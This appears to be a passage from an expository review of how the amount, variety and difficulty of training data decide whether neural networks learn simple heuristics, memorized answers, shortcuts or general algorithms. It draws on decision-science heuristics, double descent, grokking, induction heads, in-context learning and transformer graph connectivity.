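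This order is hard to learn with take-the-best because the last two cues have similar validities. Over all pairs of the eight possible objects, the three validities are 1, 0.75 and 0.625, so a small sample can easily put the last two in the wrong order. The greedy version measures the validity of those two cues only on pairs that have the same first digit, and among those pairs the second digit is always right.

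Take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version in the "Guttman" environment, where the cues are a series of thresholds. With five objects worth 1 to 5, the cues are "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on, and any cue that differs between two objects picks the right one. To see how take-the-best can do better, suppose the training objects are 1, 4 and 5, and the greedy version starts with "at least 4". That leaves only the pair of 4 and 5, which "at least 5" decides. No pairs remain for evaluating "at least 3", the only cue that separates 2 from 3. Take-the-best evaluates every cue on all the training pairs, and "at least 3" gives the right answer on two of them.

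In both environments, bias was close to zero for both versions, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference. Ignoring dependencies between cues therefore helps in some environments and hurts in others. On real data it usually helped or made no difference. In 35 of Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 data sets, the ordinary cue order did better than the greedy order at some sample sizes and worse at none. The reverse was true in 4, the two orders were indistinguishable in 22, and in the remaining 2 the greedy order overtook the ordinary one as the sample grew.

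### Conditions that favor simple rules

Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) identified three conditions under which tallying does well against regression:

- The outcome is hard to predict. The best linear combination of cues explains at most half of the variation in it.
- Data are scarce, with ten or fewer cases per cue.
- The cues correlate with each other.

Each of these makes regression weights less reliable. When two cues are so strongly correlated that they are nearly identical, the data barely determine how to divide the weight between them. Weights of 10 and −8 may fit a sample about as well as 1 and 1, but they give very different predictions for a new object on which the two cues disagree.

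In later work that Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite, Hogarth and Karelaia list low redundancy among the conditions that suit tallying. This seems to contradict the point about correlated cues, but the two claims may be about different effects. Correlation makes regression worse, but it also makes a count of cues less informative, because two cues that carry the same information count twice. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

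Tallying works best when the cues are about equally valid. Take-the-best suits cases where validities differ widely, as with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. It also does well when cues are highly redundant, because the ones it skips would add little.

Financial returns are extremely hard to predict. DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 methods for optimizing investment portfolios with the rule of dividing money equally among the options. The optimizing methods estimated their parameters from ten years of stock data, while the equal split used none. Across seven investment problems, the equal split ranked first among the 15 strategies on one measure of returns and fifth on another, and no optimizing method consistently earned more.

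### Heuristics as extreme priors

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that when simple rules predict better, a mind would gain nothing from complex strategies, even if they took no effort. Parpart and colleagues disagree, arguing that simple rules do well because they contain a useful assumption about the world, and that a method can keep this assumption without discarding information.

Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

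‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error in predicting the outcomes y from the cues X. The second penalizes large weights, as weight decay does in a neural network. θ sets the strength of the penalty, and at θ = 0 the method is ordinary regression. In Bayesian statistics, the penalty corresponds to a prior, a belief about the weights held before seeing any data.

Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the learner already knows which way each cue points. As the prior gets stronger, the data have less influence, and every weight approaches the prior mean, which is the same for all cues. The weights shrink toward zero, but their ratios approach 1, and only the ratios matter for choosing between two objects. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the method becomes tallying, which just counts cues.

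Take-the-best can be derived using a different prior that suppresses only the information about correlations between cues. In the limit, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. If the method then decides by the strongest cue that differs between the options, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

Some methods fall between ordinary regression and discarding information completely. They use all the data but give it less influence than regression does. On each of the 20 data sets from the 1999 study, one of these intermediate methods was the most accurate for training sets of 10, 20 and 115 pairs.

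This is strong evidence that better intermediate methods exist, but weaker evidence that a learner with ten examples could find them. Parpart and colleagues tried 21 prior strengths and used accuracy on the test pairs to pick the best one. A learner would not have those test results to guide its choice, whereas a heuristic does not require choosing a prior strength.

*Robust Priors for Regularized Regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2021) reduces this difficulty by pulling the weights toward a heuristic's weights instead of toward zero. If the prior is too strong, the result is still a sensible heuristic. On the same 20 data sets, this method stayed accurate at every prior strength, while ridge regression became less accurate when the prior was strong. Shuffled regression weights did not work as a prior, so the benefit depends on where the prior pulls the weights.

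Parpart's simulations also show that much of regression's error comes from having to learn the cues' directions. Regression did better than tallying when the models were given the directions in advance. When they had to learn the directions from 10 or 20 pairs, tallying beat regression on 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best beat it on 18. With little data, regression can give a weight the wrong sign, which hurts predictions more than getting its size slightly wrong.

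### Do these results carry over to neural networks?

One could argue that these results apply to neural networks because a network has to estimate a huge number of weights from limited and noisy data, and such models lose accuracy through variance. On this argument, networks that use heuristics predict better because heuristics have low variance, and this is why training produces them.

The argument applies at most to noisy tasks. Addition, for example, has no noise, and a network that has learned column addition has neither bias nor variance on numbers of the lengths it can handle.

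In decision science, take-the-best and tallying are called simple because they estimate few things from the data. A bag of heuristics can contain thousands of rules, and the network has to learn each one from the few examples to which it applies. When a network learns to add ten-digit numbers, every problem provides ten examples of single-digit addition for learning column addition, but only one for learning a rule specific to one column. In this case, low variance favors the general algorithm over the bag of heuristics.

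The argument is weakest where it claims that training selects whatever predicts best, because training selects for low loss on the training data. In the 1999 study, regression had the best fit, so selecting methods by fit alone would have rejected take-the-best. Take-the-best fits the training data worse than regression but predicts new data better, whereas a shortcut, such as using position to tell stars from moons, fits the training data well and fails later. The success of take-the-best therefore cannot explain why training leads to shortcuts. Gigerenzer and Brighton also recommend simple rules for a future that may change in unforeseen ways, but that is a separate claim about distribution shift.

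Something other than the loss could still favor a simple rule. One candidate is an objective that counts description length as well as fit. Brighton (2006) obtained very similar results when using minimum description length to choose between methods. Weight decay is another candidate. Because it has the same form as the ridge penalty, networks trained with it already lie between ordinary regression and an extreme prior.

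*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) also connects take-the-best to language models. Seven models answered questions with chains of thought of different lengths. On questions without a reliable way to check the answer, such as one-off forecasts, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 points, except in the two weakest models. This result concerns how long a trained model should reason, so it does not show which procedures training produces.

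### Double descent

The argument also assumes that more weights mean more variance, as they did in the polynomial example. But networks with far more weights than training examples often predict well, even though this assumption suggests they should predict very badly. As a model grows, its error on new data can follow a pattern called double descent, in which the error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again.

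Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are n training examples and d weights, the inputs are independent random numbers with a standard normal distribution, and the noise has variance σ². When d is well below n, one set of weights fits best, and the variance of its predictions is

σ² × d / (n − d − 1).

When d is well above n, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest weights, whose variance is

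σ² × n / (d − n − 1).

With 100 training examples, the variance changes as follows:

| Number of weights | Variance, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 weights, the model can only just fit the data, including the noise, and it needs very large weights to do so. With 1,000 weights, it can fit the same noise by changing each weight a little, which hardly affects its predictions for new inputs.

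The formula for error still holds, but the low variance comes with bias, because the smallest weights that fit the data are usually not the true ones. In this example, they miss a fraction 1 − n/d of the true signal, measured in squared weights, which is 90 percent for the largest model. A very large model predicts well only if the preference for small weights suits the task or the additional inputs carry useful information. A network's variance therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as its number of weights.

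Large language models usually differ from these cases because they see most of their training text only once or a few times. The loss on a passage the model has not seen before measures how well it predicts new text, so fit and prediction are nearly the same on average. A rule that fits worse is therefore unlikely to predict better.

### Rare patterns

However, some patterns have few examples even when the average is high. A pattern that occurs 20 times in a trillion words gives the model only 20 examples. Such rare patterns are common in language. If the frequency of a pattern is inversely proportional to its rank, as it roughly is for words, only one in eleven distinct patterns occurs more than ten times. More text does not change this proportion, because it adds new rare patterns as well as more examples of the old ones.

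For about 91 percent of patterns, then, the model has ten examples or fewer, which seems to be the condition in which tallying beats regression. The comparison is inexact because a network doesn't learn each pattern separately. It uses the same weights for many patterns, so what it learns from common ones can act as a prior for rare ones. For example, a network that has learned column addition from other sums will get a particular ten-digit sum right even if that sum never occurs in the training data.

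Scarcity should matter most for patterns that resemble nothing else in the data. Even then, the network may memorize the few examples it has instead of learning a heuristic. In the colored-digit experiment, networks shifted from relying on color to relying on shape when trained on more images, which fits the idea that scarce data favor simple rules. But the experiment varied the size of the whole training set. A direct test would vary the frequency of one pattern and keep everything else the same.

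### Networks that learned to decide

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (2022), Binz, Gershman and colleagues trained neural networks on the kind of task psychologists designed these rules for. Each task had ten comparisons between two options with four numerical features. After each comparison the network received the right answer, and it used the answers so far to estimate each feature's weight. The true weights changed from task to task, so the network had to learn a general way of estimating them. The researchers set the noise so that an ideal learner would get 85 percent of the tenth comparisons right.

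The researchers trained some networks only to predict well, and others with an added penalty on the description length of their weights. They also varied what the tasks had in common. In one version the features always appeared in order of importance, in another they all pointed in the same direction, and in a third neither was true.

| Constant across tasks | What networks with the penalty learned |
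|---|---|
| Order of importance | To rely almost entirely on the first feature |
| Direction of the features | To weight all features about equally |
| Neither | To use different weights for different features |

The networks without the penalty tended to use the same heuristics in the first few comparisons of a task, when they had little evidence, and later used weighted combinations of several features. Scarce data had some effect by itself, but the networks used a heuristic throughout a task only when the tasks had a suitable regularity and the researchers also limited description length.

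Ordinary training includes no such penalty. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's account, simple rules do better because they predict more accurately from small samples, whereas the penalty in Binz and colleagues' objective trades some accuracy for a shorter description. The heuristics in Binz and colleagues' networks are therefore a response to limited resources.

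## The amount and variety of training data

You could expand a training set of two-digit sums by adding more two-digit sums, longer sums, or subtraction problems. Each works against a different narrow solution. More two-digit sums make a lookup table longer, but they don't require any change to a bag of heuristics that already gets them right. Longer sums require new rules for the new columns.

Three theories, all tested on small transformers, describe when a general solution replaces a narrower one. In one theory, the narrower solution is a set of memorized answers. In another, it is a rule about positions in the input, and in the third, it is a list of the training tasks.

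### Grokking and circuit efficiency

In 2021, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers can begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, which they called grokking. One example is the switch described earlier from memorization to a trigonometric procedure for modular addition, which is addition with wraparound. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37, and there are 12,769 possible problems.

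Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how the trigonometric procedure works. The network turns each number a into an angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, and combines the angles of the two numbers it has to add. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

summed over the chosen values of k. The right answer scores 1 for every k. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is nearly a tie. With k = 20 that answer scores only 0.44, but an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.998. Adding the two gives the right answer a score of 2, against 1.44 and 1.58 for these wrong ones. Each value of k is a weak rule by itself, but the sum picks the right answer for every pair.

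The best-known explanation of the delay comes from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network's outputs start as logits, which are raw scores that a final step converts into probabilities. After a network has learned to answer every training example correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by raising the logits of the right answers, and this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training therefore minimizes

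cross-entropy + α × ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖, the weight norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α is the strength of weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, shifting norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one lowers the total.

Varma and colleagues argue that three ingredients are enough to produce grokking:

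1. The task has a circuit that generalizes and a circuit that memorizes, and both do well on the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. Training finds the generalizing circuit more slowly.

They checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all problems and the other correct only on the training problems. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table influenced the output. With all three ingredients, the simulation reproduced the delay. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, it never took over. When they let the influence of both tables grow at the same speed, there was no delay.

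Efficiency also depends on the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit has to store something for almost every new example, so it needs more norm as the set grows. A generalizing circuit already gets the new examples right. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, memorization takes one unit of squared norm per example, while the general algorithm takes 1,500 units in total. Memorization then needs less squared norm than the general algorithm below 1,500 examples and more above. This crossing point is the critical dataset size. The earlier comparison between a list of rules and a program was similar, but measured in nats instead of squared weights.

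Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so they still cross at 1,500 examples. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, although the time until the network generalizes may depend on it.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To test the claim about efficiency, Varma and colleagues measured the two kinds of circuit separately. They trained networks on random labels to get pure memorization. For the general algorithm, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95 percent of the logit size came from the trigonometric procedure. As the dataset grew, memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm to reach the same logits, while generalizing networks did not.

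The theory also implies that a network should lose the general algorithm if its training set becomes too small. To test this, the researchers trained networks on all 12,769 problems until they generalized, then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, the networks went back to memorizing and their test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect called ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried. On most of the other tasks they tested, weight decay also didn't affect the size at which the drop came.

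Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory than grokking. If dataset size only affected how long training takes to find the general algorithm, a network that had already found it would have kept it after the dataset was reduced, since the algorithm still fit the remaining examples perfectly.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so the theory allowed, but did not require, training to end with a mixture of them. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended in "semi-grokking," a late rise to middling test accuracy. One of these reached 83 percent. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

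The critical size is less definite than the theory suggests. Networks that started from the general algorithm fell to about 70 percent test accuracy when trained on 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights reached about 70 percent with around 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an "oversimplified concept". They say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, since other researchers had seen grokking without it. They suspect that gradient descent has another bias that works in the same direction as weight decay.

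### Later evidence on grokking

Later work has confirmed that weight decay strongly affects grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports on networks with only 12,000 weights, trained on addition modulo 10 with 80 percent of the pairs. The share of runs that generalized was 20 percent without weight decay, 27 percent at a strength of 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found a similar rise and fall. In one of their MLPs, strengthening weight decay tenfold cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000.

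These results show that whether a network generalizes within a given number of steps depends on much more than its data. They do not contradict the prediction about the critical size, because runs with weak weight decay may have been too short, and very strong weight decay can keep a network from learning anything.

Other researchers have questioned whether the weight norm matters at all. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites networks that Kumar and colleagues trained on modular addition without weight decay. These networks grokked while their weight norm was increasing, so grokking does not require the norm to shrink.

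Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, recorded the weight norm at which ordinary networks generalized, then trained new networks with the norm held at a fixed multiple, ρ, of that value. The networks generalized at whatever norm the researchers chose, but the time they needed grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled it. Changing the norm once and then letting it vary freely had little effect.

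This result is consistent with circuit efficiency. At a fixed total norm, a network still lowers its loss by shifting norm to the circuit that produces larger logits for the same norm. When the total norm is high, the memorizing circuit already makes the loss very low, so the pressure to shift norm is weak. However, Truong and colleagues did not manipulate the circuits themselves, and their law changes when the network contains layer normalization, which rescales its activations.

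Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, propose a different role for weight decay. They reused the architecture from the circuit-efficiency experiments and trained it on 20 percent of the sums modulo 117. When they periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm, the networks generalized quickly and consistently. Networks whose weight norm could change did so only with strong weight decay. The researchers conclude that generalization depends on the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights, which weight decay raises by shrinking the weights. Rescaling alone was not enough when they added layer normalization. Those networks failed to generalize until the researchers also applied weight decay to the normalization's scale parameters.

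*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the critical size. Networks trained on 20 percent of the pairs did not generalize within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. Singh and colleagues then used distillation, training new networks to also match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus. The new networks generalized from the same 20 percent, even without weight decay and while their weights grew. Singh and colleagues say that this refutes explanations based on weight decay. But the grokked network supplied information that the correct answers alone do not contain, so the experiment does not show which solution ordinary training favors.

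Ordinary training may also have failed at 20 percent because the runs were too short. Lyle and colleagues' networks generalized from the same fraction of the data on a similar task in runs of up to a million steps, and the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. A threshold measured in short runs will therefore be higher than the critical dataset size.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied why training finds a memorizing or a generalizing solution first. They trained small transformers on half of all division problems for a given prime modulus and measured how long they took to generalize. They also measured how long the same models took to memorize an equivalent amount of random data. Small models generalized with no delay, even some that had enough room to memorize the whole training set, because memorizing would have taken them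 longer. Larger models memorize faster, and grokking began near the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing. Across ten moduli, the sizes predicted from this crossover and the sizes at which grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the predictions were typically about 48 percent too high.

Their fitted formulas also implied that above a modulus of about 168, no model size would show a consistent delay. This boundary was too low, since they still found delays at 173, 181 and 191, but they found none at 197 or 199. With that much data, memorization is too slow to reliably come before generalization. The models still generalized, so the absence of a delay does not show that a model failed to learn a general algorithm.

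Together, the later studies weaken the idea that a falling weight norm causes the change. They provide less evidence about which solution training eventually settles on. Ungrokking remains good evidence that dataset size determines that solution, at least when training includes weight decay.

### Variety of layout

New examples disfavor a shortcut only if they differ in whatever the shortcut relies on. The argument that a larger dataset disfavors memorization therefore does not apply to shortcuts.

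*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) works this out for a copying task. A special token, the trigger, occurs twice in each sequence, and the network has to output the token that followed its first occurrence. In training, the same number of random filler tokens comes before each trigger. If this gap is 3, the sequence has three fillers, the trigger, the answer, three more fillers and the trigger again, so the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9.

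Two mechanisms get every training sequence right. One is an induction head, an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Interpretability researchers first described induction heads in language models, where they help continue patterns from earlier in the text. The other is a positional shortcut. When the gaps are equal, the answer to a sequence of T tokens is always at position (T + 1)/2, so the network can copy the middle token without locating the trigger. If there are two fillers before the first trigger and four before the second, the answer is at position 4, but the shortcut copies the token at position 5.

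Unlike memorization, the positional shortcut works for sequences the network has never seen, with any fillers and any answer, as long as the gaps are equal. A held-out test with equal gaps would not detect it.

Kawata and colleagues analyzed what a one-layer transformer learns from one large gradient descent step on each of its two weight matrices. Training strengthens two kinds of link in the attention weights. The first, the induction head, connects the trigger to whatever token follows an earlier trigger. The second connects the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer. Sequences with a gap of 3 link position 9 to position 5, and those with a gap of 4 link position 11 to position 6. Sequences with any gap strengthen the same induction head, but only sequences with one particular gap strengthen a given positional link.

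Attention is at first spread evenly over the sequence, so long sequences contribute less to each link than short ones. A gap of ℓ that occurs with probability q contributes roughly in proportion to q/ℓ. The strongest positional link, relative to the induction head, therefore has a strength of

R = (largest value of q/ℓ) / (sum of q/ℓ over all gaps).

This is the max-sum ratio. It equals 1 if all sequences have the same gap, and falls as the gaps become more varied. For gaps that are all equally likely, the formula gives:

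| Gaps in training | Number of different gaps | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 10 to 13 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 1 to 40 | 40 | 0.23 |
| 10 to 49 | 40 | 0.06 |

Four long gaps, from 10 to 13, do nearly as well as all forty gaps from 1 to 40. Among the forty, the gap of 1 contributes forty times as much as the gap of 40, so its positional link stays strong. The four gaps from 10 to 13 contribute almost equally.

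The researchers proved that the network generalizes to unequal gaps if R is below one threshold and fails on some sequences if R is above another. Both thresholds are of order 1/n, where n is the number of different trigger tokens. Each trigger has its own link in the induction head, which gets only 1/n of the training signal, while the positional links work for all triggers and get the full signal. The proof gives the order of the thresholds but not their exact values, so it can't be used to determine in which rows of the table the network generalizes for a given n.

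These results hold even with unlimited training data. If R is too high, more sequences with the same mix of gaps will not help.

### The cost of longer contexts

Longer gaps lower the ratio, but training on them takes more compute, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. With ten triggers and a ratio of at most 1/10, a range of equally likely gaps has to extend to 12,367 if it starts at 1, but only to 26 if it starts at 10.

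Kawata and colleagues showed that the average squared gap is lowest when the gaps run from 1 to n and the probability of each gap is proportional to its length, rather than equal for all gaps. For ten triggers, a gap of 1 has probability 1/55 and a gap of 10 has probability 10/55. All ten positional links are then equally strong, and the ratio is exactly 1/10. The average squared gap is 55, compared with 348 for equally likely gaps from 10 to 26.

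The researchers trained one-layer transformers on ranges of gaps between 3 and 15. Each test sequence had unequal gaps but the same total length as some training sequence. Accuracy tended to increase with the longest gap in training, and with more triggers, high accuracy required a wider range. When the networks failed, they often copied the token from the position where the answer would have been if the gaps were equal. This error became rarer as the range widened.

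A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but with a more gradual transition. This matters because the proof covers only a very simplified case. Its one-layer network receives the identity of the previous token as part of each input, which real transformers have to compute. The network also identifies positions by their absolute number, while many language models use relative positions, which could allow different shortcuts.

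### Variety of tasks

Language models can also learn a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The networks of Binz and colleagues did this when they estimated the importance of features from earlier comparisons. The narrow solution here is to treat every new task as one of those seen in training.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in three settings. In each, the researchers drew a fixed number of training tasks, D, from a broad distribution and generated every training sequence from those tasks.

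- In the urn setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network sees a series of draws and predicts the next ball.
- In linear regression, each task is a set of hidden weights. The network sees inputs with their noisy outputs and predicts the output for a new input.
- In classification, each task is an item with a fixed label. The network sees noisy copies of several items with their labels, followed by another copy of one of them without its label, and has to supply the label.

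In each setting, the researchers compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the current sequence comes from one of the D training tasks and weights each task by how well it explains the sequence so far. The generalizing predictor assumes that the sequence could come from any task in the broad distribution.

Suppose two training urns contain 90 percent and 20 percent red balls, and the rest are blue. After three red balls and one blue, the memorizing predictor assigns a high probability to the 90 percent urn and gives red a probability of 0.84. The generalizing predictor starts with every possible mix equally likely, so it gives red a probability of (red balls + 1) / (all balls + 2), which is 4/6, or 0.67. If the balls really come from the 90 percent urn, the memorizing predictor is more accurate. But if they come from a new urn that is half red,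 the generalizing predictor approaches the correct probability as it sees more balls, while the memorizing predictor settles on the 20 percent urn and its probability for red approaches 0.2.

In the copying task, both mechanisms get every training sequence right, but here the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss than the generalizing one, because using the list of training tasks improves its predictions on those tasks. A network that learns the generalizing predictor therefore fits its training data worse than it could.

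In linear regression, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor. Above a critical number of training tasks, the task-diversity threshold, they behaved like ridge regression, which is the generalizing predictor in this setting. Raventós and colleagues popularized this finding in 2023, although Kirsch and colleagues had already demonstrated a similar effect in image classification.

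### Loss against complexity

To explain the threshold, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it were weighing evidence for the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favor of the memorizing predictor is

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor and adjusted the estimate with a fitted exponent. The formula has the same structure as the minimum description length principle, except that evidence grows more slowly than N because networks do not make full use of every example.

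Increasing the number of tasks disfavors the memorizing predictor in two ways. Its list of tasks gets longer, which raises ΔK. Its advantage in loss also shrinks, because a long list of urns covers almost every possible mix, so assuming the list barely changes the predictions.

The researchers fitted only three numbers in each setting, and their formula then closely predicted the networks' outputs, including outputs from training runs they had not used for fitting. In linear regression, it explained 97 percent of the variation on average. This supports the idea that training trades loss against complexity, but it does not show how gradient descent does so. The researchers also tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, not on new tasks.

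Early in training, N is small and complexity dominates, so the generalizing predictor is ahead. The advantage in loss then counts for more with every step until the memorizing predictor overtakes it. A network can therefore generalize to new tasks for a while and later lose that ability. This is transient generalization, which other researchers had already observed. The formula puts the crossover at

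N* = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK and halving ΔL would multiply N* by 16. In their experiments, the crossover time also grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. When ΔL is close to zero, the crossover may never happen.

On this view, the task-diversity threshold depends on how long training lasts. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drift toward the memorizing predictor even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had claimed that with enough tasks, further training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider MLPs memorized more, which appears in the formula as a smaller penalty for complexity.

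Longer training thus favors the general solution in grokking but the narrow one in these experiments. In modular addition, the general algorithm gives exact answers, so memorization cannot fit the training data any better, and more training leads to the general algorithm because it is simpler. With urns, the narrow solution has a lower training loss, so more training leads to it.

### What counts as variety

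The three theories describe different kinds of pressure on the narrow solution:

| What the data vary in | Narrow solution | Its fit to the training data | Effect of more variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Stored answers | As good as the general solution's | Stored answers take up more weight |
| Gaps between triggers | Copying from a fixed position | As good as the general solution's | The signal for each position gets weaker |
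| Number of tasks | Assuming a task from training | Better than the general solution's | The list of tasks gets longer and less useful |

No single measure of variety would work in all three cases. A million copying sequences with the same gap would be a very large dataset, but their max-sum ratio is 1. Counting the different gaps would also be misleading, since four gaps can work nearly as well as forty. More trigger tokens make the data more varied in an obvious sense, but they make the induction head harder to learn.

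Each measure is specific to one narrow solution. Kawata and colleagues could define the max-sum ratio because they knew the shortcut would use positions. Someone preparing data for a new task may not know which shortcuts are available, and data that vary widely in most respects can still be uniform in the one a shortcut relies on. In the stars and moons experiment, for instance, the training images could have contained thousands of different stars without weakening the shortcut, as long as the stars stayed in the same two corners.

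### From small models to large ones

The experiments behind these theories all used small networks and artificial tasks, which let the researchers identify the competing solutions and vary one property of the data at a time. But this also makes the thresholds less informative about other settings. The critical dataset size for modular addition differed by a factor of about two depending on where training started, and Song and Ye had to recalibrate their predictions for each training setup. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to large models than its size. Even the direction may not hold if the added examples are too hard for the model, or if the model is trained with reinforcement learning instead of prediction.

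In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text datasets of different sizes. The amount of memorized text rose with dataset size until it reached the model's storage limit, then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to general knowledge replacing details of individual passages. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites 2024 work that found a critical amount of data in language models, with larger models needing more. This fits the finding that wider networks memorize more tasks.

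Transient generalization may carry over less well to language models. Wurgaft and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed during training, so learning those specific tasks became more and more valuable. A language model trained mostly on new text keeps encountering new tasks. The risk of losing generalization would be greater when developers train a model for a long time on a fixed collection of tasks.

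The largest gap in the evidence concerns solutions between the two extremes. Varma and colleagues note that the sharp transition in grokking depends on the absence of circuits with intermediate speed and efficiency, and they expect realistic tasks to have many such circuits. A bag of heuristics is an intermediate solution of this kind, so as data become more varied, a network could keep adding rules for a long time before a general algorithm becomes more efficient.

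An experiment by Qin and colleagues (2024) comes closer to this case. Their language models learned either a bag of heuristics or the grammar that generated the training sentences, depending on how diverse and complex those sentences were. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the same tradeoff between loss and complexity may explain the result, but they leave testing this to future work.

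## Training examples beyond the model's capacity

Harder problems make a training set more varied, which should discourage narrow solutions. But some may exceed the model's capacity, and on those only a heuristic can lower the loss. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked out how such examples change what a transformer learns, for a task where they could calculate the capacity exactly.

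A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which share an edge. Two nodes are connected if you can get from one to the other along edges, passing through any number of other nodes. The model receives the edges and must decide whether each pair of nodes is connected.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes. There are more than 10⁵⁷ such graphs, so the models could not memorize them all. The models were nearly perfect on new random graphs. The researchers then tested them on two kinds of graph that look easier, one made of two separate chains and the other of two separate cliques, which are groups of nodes that all share edges with one another. The models got almost none of these graphs entirely right, even though a network of this size can solve both kinds exactly.

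### How far each layer can reach

The general algorithm here is matrix powering. It represents the graph as a table A, called the adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for every node. The entry for nodes i and j is 1 if they share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. In A², the entry for i and j is the sum of A_ik × A_kj over all nodes k. This sum is positive exactly when some node k is at most one step from both, which means i and j are at most two steps apart. Similarly, the positive entries of Aᵐ mark the pairs at most m steps apart.

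For a chain of four nodes, the row for node 1 changes as follows:

| Matrix | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Each entry of Aᵐ counts the routes with m steps between two nodes, where staying in place counts as a step. Node 4 first gets a positive entry in A³ because it is three steps away. Once m is at least the graph's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two connected nodes, the positive entries of Aᵐ correspond exactly to the connected pairs.

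Attention can cover this distance faster than one step per layer. Suppose each node has a record of all nodes within m steps. A layer compares the records of each pair of nodes, which overlap if the nodes are at most 2m steps apart. Each node then collects every record that overlaps with its own, which extends its reach by another m steps, to 3m. In the chain, nodes 1 and 3 both have node 2 in their records, so node 1 collects node 3's record, which includes node 4. The layer computes Aᵐ × Aᵐ × Aᵐ = A³ᵐ. The reach therefore triples with each layer, from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, and is 3ᴸ after L layers.

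A disentangled transformer is a simplified transformer that has attention but no MLPs, and each layer appends its output to the earlier information instead of adding the two. Ye and colleagues proved that this design, with L layers, can solve every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ. They also proved that if the graphs have enough nodes, every L-layer model of this kind without negative weights makes a mistake on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1.

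The second proof has two cases. In the first, the model wrongly links two unconnected nodes in some graph. Only a limited number of nodes contribute to that error, so the rest can form a chain of length 3ᴸ + 1 without removing the error. In the second case, the model never links unconnected nodes. Information then travels at most 3ᴸ steps, so the model misses the connection between the ends of a chain of length 3ᴸ + 1.

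Trained networks had the same limit. Disentangled transformers with two layers got more than 99 percent of pairs right below 9 steps, and those with three layers did so below 27 steps. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also reached its limit at 9 steps.

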